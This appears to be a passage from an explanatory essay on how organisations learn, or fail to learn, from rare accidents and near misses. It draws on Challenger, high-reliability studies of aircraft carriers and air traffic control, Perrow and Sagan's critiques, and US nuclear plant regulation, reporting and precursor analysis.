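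Someone still has to supply the figure of 1 in 100. Suppose the only evidence for it is that none of the 30 power losses became an accident. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 1 in 10, on the chance that a power loss becomes an accident. Multiplying this by one power loss per hundred years gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 a year. This is the same bound that 3,000 accident-free years had already given, so counting the near misses has not tightened it.

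They tighten it only if engineers can estimate the last step separately, for instance by starting the backup generators 300 times without a failure. That would support a figure of 1 in 100 for the last step and roughly 1 in 10,000 a year overall, provided the generators are the only defence between a power loss and an accident. The American nuclear regulator's precursor programme similarly uses models of the defences that remained.

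The inference also assumes that accidents begin in the same way as near misses, and the evidence for this is mixed. Epstein's *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* describes work by the software engineer Herbert Hecht, who found that in well-tested systems, rarely used code fails more often than frequently used code, and with worse consequences. Staff may therefore learn little about a future accident from the minor faults they see every week. But Hecht also found that all the software that failed under three simultaneous rare conditions had already failed under two, and that three-quarters of the software that failed under two had already failed under one. These earlier failures were warnings, but they were also rare.

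Some accidents give no warning that anyone can detect in time. Eleazer's *Launch failures* cites the losses of a SpaceX Falcon 9 and an Orbital ATK Antares rocket, where tests and inspections had given no sign that a strut or an engine would fail.

Near-miss counts also depend on what staff choose to report. If staff fear blame, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued they often do, they will report fewer near misses. A rising count may therefore mean that the plant is becoming more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report.

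Even with a complete and accurate count, people must still decide what each event means. March, Sproull and Tamuz noted that a near-collision between two aircraft is evidence of danger but also evidence that the precautions work. An organisation cannot determine from the facts of the event alone which of these it should learn.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of this type, and the designers assumed that hot gas would damage neither. But engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The crews of all 24 flights before the accident returned safely. Engineers recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights, and on seven of the 23, hot gas had eroded or leaked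 past a ring in joints of this type.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how the engineers and managers dealt with this evidence. They looked for causes and ran tests. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and there was a second ring as a backup, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When the next damaged ring fell within the range they expected, they took it as support for their analysis, although it was also a departure from the original design. When worse damage appeared, they extended the range. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people were mostly following NASA's rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

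The flight record did not justify much confidence. Twenty-four flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 8. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Showing from the record alone that the managers were right would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss. The seven flights with damage were no more reassuring. If such damage destroyed the shuttle one time in three, all seven would still have survived about 6 per cent of the time.

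On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold would stiffen the rings. They advised against launching below 12 degrees Celsius, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The discussion had focused on flights with damage, and some of these had flown in warm weather, so the effect of temperature looked weak.

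Including the undamaged flights would have made the link with temperature clearer. All four flights below 18 degrees had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. Choosing 18 degrees as the dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. The air was at about 2 degrees when *Challenger* took off, too cold for any of the earlier flights to be a reliable guide.

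NASA repeated part of this history with a different component. A piece of foam insulation broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* in 2002. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Foam came off again at *Columbia*'s launch a few months later, and this time the damage destroyed the shuttle. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

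### Experiments on near misses

Experiments suggest that people tend to treat near misses as successes even without NASA's schedule and budget pressures. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of a space project that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

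In a second experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide when to risk damaging its wheels by driving it. The student participants had payoffs. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses, and that group made riskier choices. They argue that the near misses lowered the danger people felt, which is separate from the danger they could calculate.

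Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a hazard causes disaster half the time or 1 time in 100. Before any test, the average risk is about 25 per cent. After three escapes, the higher risk is much less plausible, and the average falls to about 7 per cent. The more someone already knows about the risk, the less an escape should change their mind, and the rover's drivers already had failure data. People can also learn from the same escape that the hazard turns up more often than anyone had thought.

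Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Their scenarios included a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and were more careful when they saw it as one that almost did. For example, a storm that left a house untouched might encourage its owner to stay next time, while one that dropped a tree on the neighbour's car might persuade them to leave. Someone writing up a near miss can therefore influence what readers learn by describing how the accident would have unfolded.

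### Do organisations learn from their failures?

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches. In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches, including 426 failures, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They used a regression to estimate how each organisation's past successes and failures affected its chance of failing next time. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, and past successes had a weaker effect. They also estimated that 89 per cent of the knowledge gained from failures remained a year later, against 34 per cent of the knowledge gained from successes. These percentages come from a parameter in the model, not from tests of what staff remembered.

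The finding may be partly an artefact of the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) examines the regression usually used in this field, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Even if every result is random, this regression associates earlier successes with failure and earlier failures with improvement. A company's launches, listed in order, can be divided into runs of successes that each end in one failure, except perhaps the last. The first association arises because, within a run, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of successes rises until a failure occurs. The second arises because, at the start of the next run, the failure count is one higher and the launches are succeeding again.

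Bennett and Snyder confirmed this by simulating sets of 1,000 random trials with a 1 per cent chance of failure and no learning. A standard significance test should find an effect in about 5 per cent of such sets, but it found one in roughly half or more.

They then studied more than 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual regression seemed to show that hospitals learned from deaths, but the effect was about twice as large when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. A better method, which looked only at the operation just before, found no sign of learning. When a patient died within a day of the transplant, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a baseline of just over 1 per cent, though the uncertainty was wide.

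That test would miss slow learning. If a hospital takes six months to investigate a death and change its procedure, the next patient will not benefit. Bennett and Snyder say that their results do not refute the earlier studies. They list the rocket study among those that used a similar method, but they did not reanalyse its data, so it is unclear how much of its result would hold up. The journal *Strategy Science* has since given Bennett and Snyder's paper its 2026 best-paper award. The award committee, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), judged that without the suggested remedies, qualitative studies are more informative here than large samples. Those qualitative studies mostly find that organisations seldom learn from failure.

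Other evidence is just as mixed. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5 per cent of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual companies might still be learning, since new companies with new rockets keep joining the industry and raising the average failure rate. In biotechnology, *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* found that past successes helped later projects more than past failures did, and that failures helped only if they came late in development.

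*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the field, contrasts transport with medicine. The risk of dying in a car accident had halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents had fallen by 70 per cent, while deaths from hospital errors showed little or no improvement. Part of their explanation is that results can be misleading. A patient may die after correct treatment or recover after a mistake, and staff who judge the treatment by the result will learn the wrong lesson in both cases. The *Atlantis* foam loss was like the second case, in that a good result followed a mistake.

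When organisations do respond to a serious error, the response may not last. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed this idea from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, which were seventeen years apart, and tested it on drug companies from 1997 to 2004. According to Polidoro's summary in Avnet's *Never Again…*, the sample included 146 companies, a third of which had a serious drug error. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents and did more drug testing, but both changes faded as other priorities returned. Patent applications and drug testing are measures of a company's attention, so the study is better evidence about attention than about later harm to patients.

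A serious error thus temporarily raises the priority of safety relative to other goals, and the lesson may fade long before the next rare failure. How quickly an organisation responds also seems to matter. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, a simulation of the same cycle, an organisation's delay in responding to one error affected how well it learned in later cycles.

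## How high-reliability organisations learn

The lessons of serious errors tend to fade, so an organisation that relied on such errors to stay alert would have to keep having them. In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to stay alert without them. These organisations ran hazardous technology for long periods with almost no serious failures, and the researchers came to call them high-reliability organisations.

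### The Berkeley studies

Todd La Porte was a political scientist, Karlene Roberts a psychologist and Gene Rochlin a physicist. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts that La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, got their team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. The team also studied the federal air traffic control system and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its power grid and Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

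Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011) explains that the team decided beforehand which organisations were highly reliable and then went to see how they worked, rather than drawing a sample. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* repeats the criteria that Rochlin later wrote down. A highly reliable organisation must stay safe to be allowed to continue, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It is reluctant to learn its main task from its own mistakes, because one serious mistake could end the whole operation.

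La Porte and Consolini reported in 1991 that American air traffic controllers had handled aircraft more than 75 million times in five years without a mid-air collision between aircraft they were tracking and directing by radar ("positive radar control"). By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate below about 1 in 25 million handlings, with 95% confidence. The upper limit per flight is higher, because several controllers handle each flight in turn.

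On the carriers, aircraft bumped into something in about 1 of every 7,000 moves around the deck. If a ship made 1,000 moves a day, it would have roughly one bump a week. That is frequent enough to learn from, and the damage is usually minor.

The aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a short, moving runway where crews refuel aircraft with the engines running, close to live bombs. Many of the crew were about twenty years old. Half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months.

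### Fixed procedures, small trials

The Navy's core flying procedures are fixed. Rochlin and colleagues call the written guidelines "the book of historical errors". These guidelines forbid actions that have gone wrong before but give little advice on how to do the job well.

Within those limits the crew learns by trial and error "in the small", as La Porte and Consolini put it. No two carriers are quite alike, so each crew has to find out how best to park aircraft on its own deck. Bad arrangements cause delays and, at worst, jam the deck. Crews can also plan moves on a scale model. One of the researchers tried this and jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

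The trials get harder in stages. Before a deployment, the crew spends many weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then many more handling them in growing numbers, so they make their beginners' mistakes while the deck is still fairly empty. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

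After every exercise, participants hold a debriefing to go over what went wrong. Anyone who thinks a procedure is mistaken can challenge it through formal channels, but cannot simply try out an alternative on the flight deck. The Navy is slow to adopt new methods because it does so only after a unit has demonstrated and documented an improvement in the field. In the 1980s, for example, operators reading sophisticated radar still logged the data in grease pencil.

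People also catch each other's errors during operations, before they cause harm. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a steel cable, and machinery below deck absorbs the pull. Separate teams set four of these machines by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can tear out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people listen as the teams call out the settings, ready to react if anything sounds wrong. After 250,000 such landings and about a million settings, the carrier *Enterprise* had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

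Nobody had to report a wrong setting that was corrected in time, so the Navy kept no record of these errors. Suppose teams get 1 setting in 1,000 wrong and the listeners catch all but 1 in 1,000 of those errors. In deployments with 35,000 settings each, the listeners would correct about 35 errors per deployment and miss one error about every 29 deployments. If the teams' error rate tripled, corrections would rise to about 105 per deployment, which anyone keeping count would notice. Without a count, the Navy might see no clear sign of the change until it lost an aircraft.

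Rochlin and colleagues thought constant staff turnover on aircraft carriers did some good. Newcomers questioned old habits, long-serving petty officers defended them, and everyone was always either teaching or learning. They argued that people in a settled workplace grow complacent. But they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison, and air traffic controllers also had an excellent record even though they rarely changed jobs.

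### Three modes of authority

La Porte and Consolini found that the same people worked under different rules at different times. In routine periods, authority depends on rank and staff follow written procedures. When the pace rises, decisions move to whoever has the most relevant skill, and seniors watch and help. In an emergency such as a fire on deck, everyone takes up a role they were assigned and have rehearsed.

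Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing a serious danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish sailors for being wrong, and they often publicly praise those who were right.

Tolerating false alarms makes sense. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless halt, it is worth halting whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000. Nearly every halt at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a navy punished sailors for unnecessary halts, they would soon start waiting until they were sure a halt was needed.

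### Substitutes for trials

The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the Berkeley group. PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of his 1987 article of that name, reports that he started from the idea that as technology becomes more complex, the people running it must too. Weick argued that when trial and error is too dangerous, they can learn from simulations, imagination and stories about other people's experience.

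A rule might require a crew to check a setting twice, while a story can also show them how the wrong setting came to look right to sensible people. On the carriers, sailors moving between ships took "sea stories" with them, and this spread the lessons. But people may embellish a story when they retell it, and they seldom tell one about an uneventful day.

Simulations contain only the problems that someone thought to include. The Navy's landing officers trained on simulators, but Rochlin and colleagues considered simulator training no substitute for experience in judging an approach by eye.

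Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". People prevent failures by constantly making adjustments, and the absence of failures makes it easy to believe that the adjustments are unnecessary.

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five hallmarks of these organisations. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises them:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat any lapse or near miss as information about the health of the whole system, and regard long success as a source of complacency.
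- Reluctance to simplify: they keep several interpretations of a problem in play and double-check each other's.
- Sensitivity to operations: they maintain a shared picture of what is going on at the moment.
- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain and recover from surprises that nobody managed to prevent.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to the people who know most about the problem. The original paper called this "underspecification of structures".

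The 1999 paper describes a sailor who reported losing a tool. All the ship's aircraft were grounded as a result, and the sailor received a commendation.

The hallmarks are hard to test because several of them are attitudes. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always say that staff should have worried more about failure. Boin and van Eeten (2013) make a similar complaint about resilience in *The Resilient Organization*, since researchers tend to infer it from an organisation's survival. A useful test would have to rate organisations on the hallmarks first and count their accidents afterwards.

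### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems would have serious accidents however well people ran them, because of two properties of their design.

Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting failures that involve three parts at once. Tight coupling means that one step follows another fast, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling error can wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants, in Perrow's view, were both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults could combine and spread before the operators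 understood them.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they can still be rare. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes him applying this to Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

Safety devices do not always make a system safer, because each one adds parts and new interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

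Suppose a device fails on 1 demand in 100, and each failure causes an accident. An equally reliable, independent backup reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000. But suppose each backup also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an accident itself.

| Backups | All devices fail | A backup causes the accident | Total per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 3 |
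| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 5,000 | about 4 |

The first backup is well worth having, but adding a second makes things slightly worse. Perrow's argument shows only that adding more redundancy stops helping at some point, and designers may not know when they have reached it.

Perrow also saw a contradiction in how such systems have to be run. They need central control and drilled responses because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but their complexity also requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is wrong. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

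Perrow's theory also implies that organisations can learn little from accidents that would prevent future ones. If each accident comes from an unusual combination of faults, that exact combination is unlikely to recur, so fixing it prevents few future accidents. Perrow recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

### Sagan and the bomber at Thule

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow, as there had been no accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion. Sagan found many near misses in the records.

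One case involved the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which was there to warn of Soviet missiles. If Thule went silent, commanders in the United States would not know whether the cause was an attack or a communications fault. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling near the base to report what had happened. The bomber was also part of the airborne force kept ready for war, so it carried four hydrogen bombs.

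On 21 January 1968, foam cushions stowed by a heating vent aboard the bomber caught fire after the crew drew extra hot air from an engine to warm the cold cabin. The crew could not put the fire out. Six of the seven men parachuted to safety and one died. The bomber crashed onto the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

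Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed on the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both at the same moment, as they would in an attack. A nuclear explosion at the site would have made the false signal more convincing. The bomber, which the Air Force had sent there to prevent a false alarm, could therefore have caused one. A defender of the system could answer that the bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion and that commanders had other sources of warning.

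Sagan was also sceptical that organisations learn well from such events. The causes are often ambiguous, and those who write the official history have interests to protect. It suits senior officers to blame a junior operator, because then nobody has to redesign anything. But the next operator faces the same hazard, and staff who fear blame report less. Secrecy makes learning even harder, because a crew cannot learn from another base's near miss if the report is classified, and outsiders cannot press for remedies for problems they have never heard of.

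Even when an organisation responds to a failure, it may fix only the fault that caused it. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet missile attack. The air defence command moved its software testing to a separate site, but the following June a faulty computer chip generated more false warnings.

### The dispute

Sagan presented the two schools as rivals, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. La Porte rejected this and described his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. According to Bourrier, Perrow would not accept that it grew out of his theory. He suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

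The three modes of authority are the best reply to Perrow's contradiction between central control and local freedom, since the carriers had both at different times. But crews have to recognise which situation they are in. In Perrow's worst cases they don't, because a serious accident looks at first like a minor fault, and they stay in the routine mode for too long.

Carriers also show that an organisation can avoid the blame that Sagan described, at least on the flight deck. It is less clear whether this extends to senior officers. Rochlin and colleagues themselves warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship was unready until the danger was well advanced.

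The two sides also had different evidence. Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group watched ordinary work. Accident files are full of confusion and broken rules, but do not show how often the same problems did no harm. Someone who spends weeks watching a competent crew sees plenty of small recoveries, but will probably never see the rare combination of faults that the crew cannot recover from.

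It is hard to tell from the record which theory is better supported, because neither predicts an accident rate. A system with one disaster in 10,000 years of operation could count as highly reliable and still be expected to have a normal accident eventually. Perrow's followers can say that any safe system has not had its accident yet, while his opponents can deny that an organisation that fails was ever truly a high-reliability organisation.

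Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both schools in *Organization Studies*, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Leveson cites the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors detected the jolt of the landing legs unfolding, the software registered this as touchdown, and it shut off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. Each part did what its designers had specified. Similarly, a crew that carries out every procedure perfectly can cause an accident if the procedures do not fit together.

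### Chosen for success

The Berkeley group studied only successful organisations, so it could not show which habits had made them succeed. If nine in ten reliable organisations hold debriefings, but so do nine in ten unreliable ones, debriefings do not explain the difference in reliability. Roberts accepts that most research in the field still selects only successful organisations.

She also concedes that the researchers knew little about the organisations' history, so they could not tell which practices still served a purpose. She illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why. A veteran of the First World War explained that the man was in the position once used to hold the horses that pulled the gun.

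The team also studied parts of organisations, and reliability in one part may not spread to the rest. Pacific Gas and Electric was one of the original cases, but in 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people.

The organisations studied were also unusually well resourced. An aircraft carrier needs experienced petty officers, long periods at sea and people who can take over each other's jobs, and the Navy paid for all of this. A private company may find it hard to justify so much spare capacity to its shareholders, particularly after years in which nothing has gone wrong.

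Critics add that these organisations worked in stable surroundings, which fits air traffic control better than the carriers. Rochlin and colleagues noted that new equipment was rare in air traffic control and that controllers kept aircraft five miles apart, well away from the limits of safe operation. In Perrow's terms, this spacing loosens the coupling, so part of the controllers' success may come from a design that gives them time to correct mistakes. On the carriers, the crews and aircraft kept changing, but the basic task did not, and the Navy had practised it for decades.

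Many of the lessons from those decades came from crashes. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy counted 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not rates, and better aircraft and ships account for some of the fall. Still, the crews of the 1980s could avoid learning by disaster partly because earlier crews had learned that way. When the Soviet Union was building its first large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues expected its navy to need several training cycles of two or three years each, and to lose lives while learning unless it was remarkably lucky. Operators of a new technology also start without a record of past errors to learn from.

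### Later tests

Boin and van Eeten examined California's grid operator, which had the traits the Berkeley school describes. Its surroundings became unstable during the state's electricity crisis of 2000–2001. The organisation normally left only about 1 per cent of demand to balance at the last minute, but when the market broke down, this rose to about a quarter, roughly 10,000 of 40,000 megawatts. Analysts moved into the control room to help the operators, who made illegal off-the-record calls to persuade power companies to supply more. Blackouts stayed at about the level of earlier years.

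The result supports the idea that authority should move to people with expertise, but the operators did not avoid trial and error. They improvised constantly, broke reliability standards and credited luck for some of their success. Boin and van Eeten note that NASA had many of the same traits and lost two space shuttles. The traits may help, but evidently do not guarantee safety.

Practices can also vary widely within an industry. Bourrier found that staff at some of the four nuclear power plants she studied often adjusted their procedures informally, while staff at others rarely did. She attributed the difference to how each plant organised its work. Managers who blame a poor safety culture for broken rules may therefore need to check first whether the rules are workable.

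Hospitals took up the idea after a 1999 report from the American Institute of Medicine drew attention to deaths from preventable errors. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) had intensive care units adopt a short, fixed set of precautions for inserting catheters (tubes) into large veins. Except in an emergency, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, much as a sailor can halt flying. Within eighteen months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, but the study had no control group. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections also fell when English hospitals copied the programme. However, they fell in units that had not yet started it too, so some other cause probably contributed.

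A randomised trial of teamwork training was less encouraging. Peter Nielsen and colleagues (2007) studied fifteen American hospitals, some of which gave their maternity staff a course based on methods from aviation. Across more than 28,000 births, they found no significant difference in harm to mothers or babies, though staff at the trained hospitals started emergency caesareans sooner. The trial tested one course over a fairly short period, so it does not rule out benefits from a longer effort that also changes procedures and authority.

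The number of reported errors is a poor measure of whether programmes for learning from failure work. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors, apparently because staff felt able to speak openly.

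## Nuclear power: fixed designs and shared experience

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. In the first moments, the radioactive products of fission still give off six or seven per cent of full output, about 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and the fuel will melt if nothing carries that heat away. Nobody can repair a melted core, and people living nearby may lose their homes for decades. The industry therefore restricts changes to licensed plants and tries to learn from small faults at hundreds of them.

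### Defence in depth

The nuclear industry calls protection in layers "defence in depth", and the IAEA describes five levels. Designers and operators try first to prevent faults, then to detect and correct those that happen. If a fault grows into an accident, emergency cooling and other safety systems should keep the core intact. If the core melts, the containment building and special procedures should limit what escapes. The last level is emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation.

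The levels are much less useful when one cause can defeat several of them. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables. Cables for many of one reactor's emergency cooling systems ran through the same space, so the fire disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. The operators kept the core covered by improvising with a pump that was not part of the emergency equipment.

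### Who may change a plant

An American nuclear plant's licensing basis consists of the regulations that apply to the plant, the conditions in its licence, the owner's commitments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a long safety report on the accidents the plant should survive. These documents fix the plant's design, but not every formal review of a change goes to the NRC. Under NRC rule 10 CFR 50.59, the owner first decides whether a change needs approval, according to a 1997 NRC staff paper.

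eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, lists eight criteria for when a change needs approval. Owners need approval if a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of a known accident or malfunction. They also need it if the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The remaining criteria protect the design limits of the barriers around the fuel and the calculation methods behind the safety report. Owners must keep a written justification for changes they make without approval and send the NRC a summary of them at least every two years.

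Suppose an owner wants to replace the controllers on two emergency pumps with digital ones that run the same program. Each new controller may be more reliable than the old one, but a software fault could now stop both pumps at once. If the safety report considered only the loss of one pump, losing both would be a malfunction with a new result, and the owner would need approval even if the average failure rate fell.

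The rule applies only when an owner proposes a change. Scientists may discover that a nearby fault can produce larger earthquakes than those assumed in the safety report, but the plant has not changed, so someone else has to reopen the question. In the United States, the NRC can do so by ordering a backfit, a change to a plant or its procedures that results from a new or newly interpreted requirement.

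Under 10 CFR 50.109, reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC normally has to show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It must also consider whether the change would make the plant more complex, which is one of Perrow's worries about safety devices. The NRC doesn't need this analysis if the plant is breaking existing requirements, or if it finds that the public would otherwise lack "adequate protection". Before the NRC tightened the rule in 1985, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that the NRC and the utilities disagreed about what counted as a backfit, and wanted a designated official to approve each one based on a documented analysis. In the court case that followed the 1985 change, judges ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, according to ELR's summary, *Union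 of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

The cost test depends heavily on the estimated risk. Suppose a backfit costs $20 million and would halve the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, at a plant with 30 years left to run. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the backfit prevents an expected $150 million of damage and passes. If the chance is 1 in a million, it prevents only $1.5 million and fails. A regulator who underestimated the chance a hundredfold would therefore reject this backfit, even after a careful analysis.

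### Reporting and peer review

American plant owners must report certain faults, shutdowns and safety-system failures to the NRC, usually within 60 days. National regulators share the more instructive events with other countries through a reporting system run by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency. In the 1970s the NRC received thousands of reports a year, but it had no office whose main job was to look for patterns in them.

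American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to watch work at each plant for a couple of weeks. It then grades the plant and tells the chief executive the result. INPO also analyses events across the industry and recommends changes, and teams on later visits check whether plants have made them.

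*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why competitors accepted this. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to care about the worst operator in the country. Executives also heard each other's grades at private meetings, and a poor grade could raise a company's insurance premiums. When the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO pressed the owner's board to replace its senior management, and the company's president soon resigned.

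INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Staff probably speak more freely as a result, which partly addresses Sagan's worry about blame, but outsiders cannot check whether INPO is strict enough. INPO's influence also depends on the regulator. It had criticized Peach Bottom for years before the shutdown, but the owner did not fix the problem.

### Scoring near misses

In 1979 the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close individual events came to damaging a reactor core. In a mathematical model of the plant, analysts mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed and leave everything else at its usual failure probability. The model then gives the chance that the core would have been damaged.

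Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and if neither starts there is a 1 in 10 chance that power returns too late to save the core. If both generators are available and their failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 1 in 25,000. If one is out for maintenance, it is 1 in 500. Staff who got through one storm of each kind without damage might remember both as equally uneventful, even though core damage was 50 times more likely with one generator out.

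The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. If a fault went undetected for a time, analysts calculate how much it added to the risk in that period.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has one of the highest scores of recent decades. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was still holding back water at some 150 times atmospheric pressure. NRC analysts estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year. Davis-Besse had been warned in time, because French engineers had found cracks in similar parts in 1991, and in 2001 the NRC asked American plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. But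 the owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February.

The scores can only be as good as the models. In 1982 the programme's first report used events from the 1970s to estimate a core-damage rate of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and INPO replied that the true rate was far lower. Much of the argument was about how to account for operators who might have prevented core damage. The models also leave out any route to an accident that nobody has thought of.

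### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse had also produced an important warning 25 years earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at the top of its cooling system opened and stuck. Water escaped, but steam forming elsewhere in the system raised the water level in the only tank where operators could see it. They thought there was too much water and turned down the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes someone realised that the relief valve was open, and stopped the leak by closing another valve behind it. The new reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so the core was not damaged. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage from such an event at about 7 in 100.

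Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the plant, understood what this meant. One proposed new instructions in November 1977 telling operators at all the company's plants not to stop the pumps too early. Another, Bert Dunn, warned in February 1978 that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. The manager who would have sent out the instructions worried that following them could overfill the system, and asked colleagues to check. They did not answer for months, and the instructions had still not been sent in March 1979.

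On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, while the reactor was near full power. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They too turned down the pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted. The reactor never ran again, but containment kept in most of the radioactive material.

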